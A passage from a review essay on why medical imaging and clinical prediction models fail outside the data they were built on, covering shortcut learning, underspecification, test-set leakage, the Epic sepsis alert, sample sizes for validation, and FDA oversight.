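Finally, people may use the output in ways its makers did not expect. Technicians in the MAVARIC trial passed over abnormal cells that the machine had shown them, and American radiologists using computer-aided detection recalled more women without finding more cancers. A larger training set would not have corrected the technicians' errors. The Swedish MASAI trial used a better program, but it also changed the readers' job, because the software determined which mammograms got a second reader.

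### Rules that tie on the internal test

Failures in which the label was correlated with the source of the data are the hardest to notice beforehand, because the score on the development data looks so good. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. It did no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned the positions.

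At least three features separated the groups in the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images showed that shape was the right one to use. Networks tend to learn whichever rule is easiest, partly because the usual training methods favour simple functions and do little to make a network learn more features once one separates the groups. A metal marker on an X-ray is easier to learn than pneumonia, which varies from patient to patient and resembles other conditions.

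Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test cases from the same source as the training cases but fails on systematically different ones. This definition fits the star detector and the COVID-19 networks. It fits less well when a misleading feature is common everywhere, such as the word "PORTABLE" on an X-ray, because a detector that relies on it may also pass a test at another hospital. A safer test for medical purposes is whether the feature is a sign of the disease.

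A small example shows why an internal test can't choose between such rules. Suppose a detector scores X-rays like this, where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

score = *a* × shadow on the lung + *b* × metal marker

In the development data, every patient with pneumonia has both features and every healthy patient has neither, so any detector with *a* + *b* = 1 gives all the sick patients a score of 1 and all the healthy ones a score of 0. At a hospital that doesn't use markers, sick patients score only *a*. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector with *a* = 0.9 finds all of them and a detector with *a* = 0.1 finds none, even though both classified the development data perfectly.

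Another 100,000 patients from the original hospital would not show whether the detector relies on the shadow or the marker, because every one of them would have both or neither. A larger sample reduces overfitting and makes the internal score more precise, but separating the two features requires patients who have one without the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many detectors that do equally well on held-out data. Which one the developers get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. They distinguish this from cases such as surgical ink. A surgeon may have marked a mole because of something the photograph doesn't show, so a network must use the ink to get the best possible score on inked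 images, and every network trained on them should have the same fault. In an underspecified case, a sound detector would have scored just as well, and the same training procedure could have produced it.

Training the same design several times can show whether the data or the training procedure caused the failure. If all the copies fail on new data in the same way, the data are probably the cause. If they score the same on the internal test but differ on new data, the procedure is underspecified.

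D'Amour and colleagues tried this with ten skin disease classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The classifiers' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To check whether this was only because the groups were small, the researchers shuffled the skin types among the test images. Shuffling produced as much variation as the real labels 3% of the time for Fitzpatrick type IV, and between 29% and 54% of the time for the other three types they tested. With four types, at least one result as low as 3% would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this is only a hint, and the researchers call it exploratory.

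The evidence from language models is stronger. Researchers built 100 versions of one model, in five families that each shared an initial round of training. On a test of sentence similarity, the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But their answers followed the real shares of women in different occupations to widely varying degrees, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. On a related task, versions from the same family tended to resemble each other. Medical developers also build many detectors on a few shared networks, so a chance effect of a network's initial training could carry over to every detector built on it.

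### A few patients who break the pattern

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them and the other 5% were exceptions. They then tested the networks on images with no such link and on images with the link reversed.

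| Training method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rebalanced, with sex and disease kept separate | 0.88 | 0.85 |

A detector that used only the patient's sex would have scored 0.50 in the middle column and 0.05 in the last one. The ordinary network therefore used some information from the lungs, but it relied on sex enough to do worse than guessing once the link reversed.

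Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations more often during training. It adds no patients, so the improvement from 0.46 to 0.84 came from the rare 5% of images already in the training data. The method in the last row also splits the network's internal summary of each image into a part for the disease and a part for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. This addition made almost no difference on the chest X-rays. It helped more on retinal scans with artificial noise, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both methods.

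These results are encouraging for a known problem. But each experiment had one misleading feature, which the researchers had labelled on the training images, and the networks were fairly small. A hospital has many such features, and a network may combine several of them, as the COVID-19 detectors showed. Rebalancing also works by showing the network exceptions more often, so it is impossible when there are none, as in the GitHub–NIH collection of COVID-19 images.

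### Test images that were also training images

An internal test is even less informative if its cases were not held out from training. Some COVID-19 results were hard to interpret because developers had merged collections that contained the same X-rays, which caused data to leak between the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) looked for leakage in public collections of brain scans, on which published programs routinely report accuracies above 98%.

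In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) were nearly identical to images in the training set. In another, SARTAJ, 88 of the 394 test images (22.3%) were exact copies of training images. About 83% of SARTAJ was also in the larger collection, so a developer who trained on the larger collection and used SARTAJ for "external validation" would mostly be testing on training images.

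Different images of the same patient can also leak information from the training set to the test set. One source of the larger collection had 3,064 images from only 233 people. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test images to known patients, and 192 of those images (95.5%) showed a person who also appeared in the training set. The 201 images are only 12.6% of the test set, so the share could differ for the rest.

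The collection also tied source to diagnosis, because its scans without tumours came from a different place from those with tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program using only properties of the image files, such as their size in bytes and dimensions. It told tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959. The best neural network reached 0.989, and ResNet-50, a popular older design, reached 0.967. The networks weren't given the file properties, so this doesn't prove that they used the source. But a score of 0.967 is poor evidence that a network can recognise a tumour when file properties alone give 0.959.

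The researchers then removed all 460 duplicated images from the test set, expecting the scores to fall. On the harder task of naming the tumour type, the average balanced accuracy of nine network designs rose by 0.009 instead, and the best design stayed at 0.950. Perhaps the duplicated images were harder than the rest, or the networks had not trained long enough to memorise individual scans.

Leakage may still have done harm. The cleaned test set probably still contained many patients from the training set, and an image's source was certainly still linked to its diagnosis. The networks lost only 0.03 on average on the SARTAJ images that remained after the team removed the overlap, but SARTAJ was one of the sources of the training collection, so those images hardly represented a new hospital.

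### The tank story

Long before these studies, teachers of neural networks warned students with a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It classified held-out photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks in different weather from the pictures without them, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

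*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story about a neural network trained to detect tanks, concludes that the experiment probably never happened. The versions differ on whether the tanks were in sunshine or under cloud, and in some the clue is instead the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. The Army finds the mistake within hours, during a demonstration, or after putting the network into real tanks. Nobody who tells the story cites a report of the experiment.

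In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on a real project to find tanks in aerial photographs, using a simple layered network, at the electronics company Philco. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his account nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure. The program worked on outlines rather than raw photographs, which removes most differences in overall brightness.

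The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had raised an objection at a talk about such a network some fifty years earlier, suggesting that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anybody had checked. According to the essay, his question turned into a finding as people retold it, especially since the Philco group could not publish its classified results. This is plausible, though it is a guess that the talk was about the Philco project.

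The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published the story in a 1992 article. *Detecting Tanks* quotes the article, which calls the story a "legend", and uses its date to rule out a later image collection as the story's source. In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told the story again without calling it a legend.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had a similar failure with insects. His students photographed specimens of 54 kinds in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, and a heatmap revealed that the classifier had learned to tell the kinds apart by their bubbles. The laboratory that ran its healthy samples before its cancer samples had also made the mistake of processing one group at a time.

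The essay goes further and argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now start from networks trained on millions of varied pictures and vary the brightness of their own images, so a network is unlikely to depend on brightness alone. Detectors usually get worse on a different collection of images without becoming useless. In one experiment on ordinary photographs, a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. The essay also argues that if dataset bias were so serious, people would give real examples instead of repeating a fiction.

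This point is reasonable for ordinary photographs, and the average loss of 6% in the radiology review partly supports it. But medicine has real examples. Diseased cases are scarce and often come from a few specialized sites, so source and diagnosis go together more often than they would for cars. The essay also suggests that surgical ink may be a useful clue, since it records a doctor's concern. That could help a computer that reads old photographs, but not the doctor who made the mark and wants a second opinion.

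### Larger models and larger datasets

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that much larger collections of training pictures would end such mistakes, even if varied pictures protect against them. Their reason was that even very large collections contain systematic biases. Newer results mostly support their doubt, though there is some evidence against it.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on about 1,800 from another hospital system. For collapsed lungs, the 121-layer design used in CheXNet fell from an AUC of 0.935 to 0.810, while ResNet-50 fell from 0.914 to 0.836, which reversed their ranking. For fluid around the lungs, both networks lost between 0.07 and 0.08, and their AUCs stayed about equal.

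The reversal is weak evidence. The Stanford test had only 202 images, which the team had also used to choose the final version of each network, and the two networks' confidence intervals overlap at both places. The losses are better established, because three of the four are too large to be explained by chance. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the networks' confidence using Stanford images. At the other hospital system, this made the networks more confident in their wrong answers in all four comparisons.

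Pathology provides a better test of scale. Its largest programs are foundation models, which developers train on a very large and general collection of tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so each laboratory's slides are recognisable. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models and found that all of them strongly represented which medical centre a slide came from. The centre was easier to predict from a model's output than the type of cancer was.

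As with the pneumonia detectors, this alone does not prove that a model relies on the hospital. But De Jong and colleagues also found that when a classifier built on one of the models got a cancer wrong, it tended to confuse the image with other types of cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that biological features outweighed the signature of the centre in only one of the ten models, and only slightly.

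*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a comparison of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues. The models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Evening out the stain colours and then correcting the models' output for differences between centres did not remove the loss of performance. But models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. With 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, so training on more data, or something that comes with it, probably helps.

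Size alone does not seem to determine how well a detector works on new patients. Smaller networks had the same gap as larger ones in the COVID-19 experiments, and adding mammograms from China and the United States made the Newfoundland program worse. The pathology result may instead be due to the variety of the slides, because larger collections usually come from more laboratories. Slides from a new laboratory can help a detector distinguish the look of a stain from the look of a cancer, if they include both cancers and healthy tissue.

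## Evaluation practices that would have shown the failures earlier

The developers could have found most of these faults before release, sometimes without collecting new cases. Some of the necessary tests take a few hours on a computer, while others take years and tens of thousands of patients, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### Untouched test cases

A developer can fix the threshold before scoring cases that played no part in any earlier decision. Courtney and colleagues could have done this with the Cytoanalyzer by setting its threshold on 11 of their 21 positive smears and counting the misses among the other 10. But about half the time, the lowest of the 21 scores would have been among the 11, and the test would have shown no misses. Fixing the threshold first removes the bias of choosing it on the test cases, but it can't make up for a shortage of diseased cases. It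 also wouldn't have exposed the failures of the COVID-19 detectors, because their held-out images had the same arrows and side markers as the training images.

*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends nested cross-validation for hospitals with too few cases to set any aside for testing. The developers divide their cases into, say, five parts, build and tune a detector on four, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set. All the tuning happens within the four parts, so no case influences the detector that is tested on it.

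### How many diseased cases are enough

Developers should also report a confidence interval for sensitivity. Its width depends on the number of diseased cases and is unaffected by the number of healthy ones. For the Cytoanalyzer's 21 out of 21, the 95% interval would have run from 84% to 100%, even before allowing for how Courtney and colleagues chose the cut-off. PAPNET's maker didn't report how many smears its perfect in-house record covered, so nobody could calculate an interval for it.

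Suppose that a developer wants to show that a detector's sensitivity is above 90%, in the sense that the whole 95% interval lies above 90%. The developer calculates how often a detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would do at least as well by luck. The result passes if the answer is no more than 2.5%. For a detector that finds all *n* diseased cases, the condition is:

0.9^*n* ≤ 0.025, so *n* ≥ ln 0.025 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 35.01

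Passing therefore requires 36 cases with no misses. The 1969 study of CEA included 36 patients with bowel cancer, but the test missed one, so it would not have passed.

Few detectors find every diseased case, so a developer should plan for some misses. The table gives the smallest number of diseased cases that allows each number of misses. The last column assumes that five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

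| Diseased cases | Misses allowed | Chance that a detector with a true sensitivity of 95% passes | Women screened to find that many cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 16% | 7,200 |
| 54 | 1 | 24% | 10,800 |
| 114 | 5 | 49% | 22,800 |
| 231 | 14 | 82% | 46,200 |

A good detector would usually fail the test with 36 cases. If its true sensitivity were 92% instead of 95%, the developer would need to test it on about 340,000 women, about 1,700 of them with cancer, to have an 80% chance of passing.

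These numbers are why enriched sets are so tempting. A reasonable compromise is to take every cancer from several years of a screening programme, including those found between screenings, and a random sample of the programme's healthy women. The researchers can then measure sensitivity and specificity separately and calculate the positive predictive value at the programme's real prevalence.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, though, and would have given no warning of the pneumonia detector's drop at Indiana.

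### Baselines and splits

Developers can also check how high a score is possible without looking at the disease. The hospital-only baseline from the pneumonia study is one such check. More generally, they can train the same network on images with the lungs blacked out, or on the borders alone. If it still scores well, it can predict the diagnosis from the source of the image.

Training a program on images with the lungs removed would have exposed the flaw in the COVID-19 datasets. The equivalent for the ovarian cancer spectra would have been to train a program on the noisy low end alone. Removing the mole from skin images would probably have revealed the problem with surgical ink too, because the ink lies on the surrounding skin. Removing the lungs would have missed the problem with chest drains, which lie across them. Heatmaps can help find such cues, although they were a poor guide to individual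 errors.

A developer with data from several hospitals can hold out one whole hospital, train on the rest, and repeat this for each hospital in turn. In the pneumonia data from NIH and Mount Sinai, detectors trained at one hospital and tested at the other had AUCs of 0.695 and 0.717, so this method would have given those scores instead of the internal AUC of 0.931.

Splitting by date works the same way, with earlier patients used for training and later ones for testing. It would have shown that EuroSCORE was going out of date. A laboratory that ran all its healthy samples before its cancer samples would have discovered the mistake when it tried to split them by date, because the later samples would all have been cancers.

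Splitting a dataset by clinic or by year cannot reveal a gap shared by every part of it. DeepDerm's developers had few images of dark skin from any source, so they could have used either split and still missed the model's weakness on dark skin.

### New patients from other hospitals

External validation takes more work, because researchers have to obtain cases from other hospitals and establish who had the disease. They learn the most from testing consecutive patients, meaning everyone who would have had the test over some period. A study of consecutive patients with bowel symptoms would have exposed CEA's false positives in 1969, because many of those patients would have had inflamed bowels. Testing DeepDerm on consecutive patients would have included the worrying but harmless lesions that doctors send for biopsy.

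Researchers need to count the cases that a detector rejects and decide what would happen to those patients. The test of Google's eye detector on stored Thai photographs left out the unreadable ones. If the researchers had counted them, the clinics would have known to expect rejected photographs, though not how many.

Reporting results by subgroup would have exposed the detector that did well on collapsed lungs only in patients who had already been treated. But each subgroup needs enough diseased cases. The Stanford skin study had 48 cancers on dark skin, enough to reveal a large gap in performance but too few to measure it precisely.

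At each site, researchers should compare predicted risks with how often the disease occurs, and check whether the old threshold is still appropriate. They can start checking the threshold before they have any diagnoses, by counting alerts. The chest X-ray network that flagged only one of the 121 Stanford patients who had fluid in their lungs must have been flagging almost nobody, and a count of its alerts would have shown this on the first day.

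Even careful external validation can miss shortcuts that work at many hospitals, and some of the COVID-19 detectors relied on such shortcuts. External validation also doesn't measure what doctors will do with a detector's results.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals sometimes adopt a detector widely before anyone outside the company that made it has published a test of it. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, released a sepsis alert called the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score from the patient's record and alerted staff if the score was above their hospital's threshold. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's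 *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis alert by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they called its first independent validation. They tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, with alerts for 18% of all patients. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

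Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team willing to check many patients, and that customers could see the full formula. A spokesperson added that the system had helped save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked it to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

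The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it would also have found even fewer of the patients with sepsis, less than a third. The argument about tuning is stronger, because refitting a model to local patients can improve how well it ranks them.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well under this definition by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

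Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so they could act as a shortcut, as chest drains did. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when Michigan researchers, in a later study, used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests. Epic could have run this check before release, because it needs only old records with the later entries removed.

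In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* had already pooled three outside studies of the first version.

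| Version | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| | Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| | Pooled outside studies | 0.65 |
| | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model beat the original at all four health systems, and this time Epic's figures were about right. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the hospital in Michigan had used Emory Healthcare's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

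The new model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If they count as missed, the sensitivity of 60% falls to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many of them were presumably so ill on arrival that their doctors needed no alert, but a hospital that buys the software should know about them.

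By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version. More than 100 were still using the original.

### Dismissing normal mammograms in Newfoundland

In *TRUST*, a September 2026 preprint, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues tested a detector at an outside institution with a locally chosen threshold. The detector was meant to identify mammograms so clearly normal that no radiologist needs to read them. They kept an existing network fixed and trained only a final layer, on 11,913 examinations from Emory and an Australian screening programme. Before each round of training, they recalculated the score below which the detector would dismiss an image, then added a penalty for any image with cancer that scored below that threshold or only slightly above it.

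Shafie and colleagues tested the resulting detector on the Newfoundland screening collection, which had supplied none of the training data. They used a fifth of the Newfoundland examinations to choose a threshold and tested it on the remaining 4,797, which included 119 cancers.

| Newfoundland results | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| Examinations dismissed, aiming for 98% sensitivity | Did not reach 98% | 12.95% |
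| Examinations dismissed, aiming for 95% sensitivity | 13.55% | 19.87% |

The published figures imply that the program dismissed 621 examinations at the stricter setting, including one that showed cancer, and 953 at the looser setting, including five that did. Many screening programmes would be interested if radiologists really could leave 13% of mammograms unread while missing one cancer in 119.

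However, the fifth of the examinations used to choose the threshold held only 30 cancers. A sensitivity of at least 98% on 30 cancers means finding all of them, so the threshold was simply the lowest score among the 30, as with the Cytoanalyzer. To reach 98% on the 119 test cancers, a program could miss no more than two. It would miss three or more whenever the three lowest-scoring cancers of all 149 happened to be in the test set:

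(119 × 118 × 117) ÷ (149 × 148 × 147) ≈ 0.51

Any program would therefore have failed the stricter test about half the time by chance, depending on how the data were split. The failure of ordinary training and the success of the new method are both weak evidence that the new method is better. The new method also dismissed the most examinations in cross-validation on both collections, which is more convincing, though those tests had the same weakness in choosing thresholds.

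Shafie and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the share of dismissed women who had cancer, which they call certified. At the stricter setting, the limit was 1.06%, with 99% confidence. That is less than half the 2.5% cancer rate in the test set, but in a population where only 0.5% of women have cancer, a program could meet the same limit by dismissing women at random. A limit on the share of all cancers that the program misses would be more useful, but it would require far more than 119 cancer cases.

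The study used stored images, so no woman went without a reading because of it. Its AUC of about 0.72 is well below that of commercial programs.

### Silent running, trials and monitoring

Once a hospital has the software, it can run it silently, scoring patients as they arrive without showing anyone the output. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as an intermediate step before doctors act on the scores. Google's mammography team in England learned from a silent run that they had to reset their threshold. At the Thai eye clinics, a silent run would have shown within days how many photographs the software rejected, though not how wasted journeys affected the patients.

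Running a detector silently also keeps it from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. Wong and colleagues could not rule out this influence for the new sepsis model, because its alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the definition of sepsis. Running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so only the original ran silently.

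Only a prospective study, preferably randomised, in which people act on the detector's output can show how they use it. A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the output, would not have revealed that technicians in the MAVARIC trial passed over abnormal cells in front of them, or that American radiologists recalled more women because of computer-aided detection.

A trial's choice of outcomes determines what it can show. In AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*, the physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee want mammography software to find more invasive cancers with a poor prognosis and to reduce interval cancers. The MASAI trial measured both, which required more than 100,000 women. Even a trial that large may miss rare harms.

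After release, staff can watch some signs daily, such as the share of patients flagged and the share of images rejected. A sudden change after a new scanner arrives is a good reason to check some cases by hand. Missed cancers take longer to appear, so a programme has to link its results to a cancer registry for years. Comparing predicted and actual deaths over time would have caught EuroSCORE's decline. Monitoring is much less useful for finding a fault present from the start, such as a reliance on chest drains, because the fault doesn't cause a change in the results over time.

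### What regulators and journals ask for

American regulators do not require most of these tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the FDA's main route to market, 510(k), requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of devices can rest on little clinical evidence. De Novo, a separate route for new kinds of device, does require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

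*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but they also differed in other ways. Products that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about a study raised the rate by 39%, with an uncertainty range from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

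Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that among 950 AI-enabled devices, those without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the usual share for 510(k) devices. They suggest that the FDA require prospective evaluation, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies further evidence.

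Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy. Somebody has to notice a fault before a company recalls a product, and a program that misses cancers leaves few signs until the cancers grow. Some recalls also concern physical hazards unrelated to the software's accuracy.

In addition to regulation, Elmore and Lee propose that insurers cover a new tool only while its maker collects evidence on patients' outcomes, and that insurers review this evidence periodically. Medicare set no such condition when it increased its payments for computer-aided detection.

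Three recent standards cover what researchers should publish. One of them, STARD-AI, applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people helped to draw it up (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). According to *AUDIT-AI*, 14 of its 40 items are new and four are revisions of an older checklist.

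Many of the items address failures seen in the seven cases. Researchers must report whether they enrolled consecutive patients, whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, how they chose the sample size and how they handled unclear results. They must also report how severe the disease was, what other conditions the people without it had, and whether the disease was about as common in the sample as in the intended population. If the 1969 CEA study had reported these details, readers could have seen that it included no patients with early cancers or inflamed bowels.

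TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, such as the sepsis alert. Its purpose, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is to make reports complete enough for others to appraise the model. Readers can judge such a study with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover four areas, which are the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes mellitus after gestational diabetes* explains that a single "no" or "probably no" in one of these areas of the evaluation part indicates a high risk of bias in that area.

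Reporting standards can't make researchers do the tests, but they let readers see what is missing. In one completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the spaces for sample size, error and bias analysis, and study registration are blank. The Cambridge reviewers of COVID-19 detectors had to exclude most papers because they could not tell what the researchers had done.

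### Slow trials and local checks

One objection to requiring trials is that the software changes before they finish. MASAI took nearly five years from its first patients to its final results, while Transpara went from version 1.7 to 2.1. Researchers can partly answer this by running each new version on the trial's stored mammograms, since they already know which women developed cancer. This would show whether the scores had changed, but not whether radiologists would respond to them differently. Elmore and Lee suggest building image collections for this purpose and adding to them as equipment and populations change.

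A detector's good result at one hospital is also weak evidence that it will work at the next. In outside tests, the original sepsis alert's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Chance explained almost none of the variation between the studies in the meta-analysis. In a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

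*From bedside to bench* concludes that no tool is ever fully validated, and that researchers must repeat external validation as populations and care change. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for every clinic to test a model before using it and to keep checking it afterwards. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, in which the tests a model needs depend on where people intend to use it. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients mainly needs local tests, while a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs results from many of them.

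Local validation is seriously limited by the number of diseased patients. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of them with cancer, would need more than four and a half years to collect the 231 cancers in the sample-size example. By then the clinic would probably have a new version of the software.

A clinic needs far fewer cases to detect a large drop in sensitivity than a small one. If a program found only 15 of its first 30 cancers, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 31% to 69%, low enough to reject a claim of 90%. A local test can therefore catch a badly placed threshold or a program that fails on the clinic's equipment, but detecting smaller losses requires many clinics to pool their results for the same version of the program.

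The editorial published with the Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to test such models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. It added that hospitals may be unable to test more complex models on their own, in which case developers should publish detailed results or share their code and data on request.
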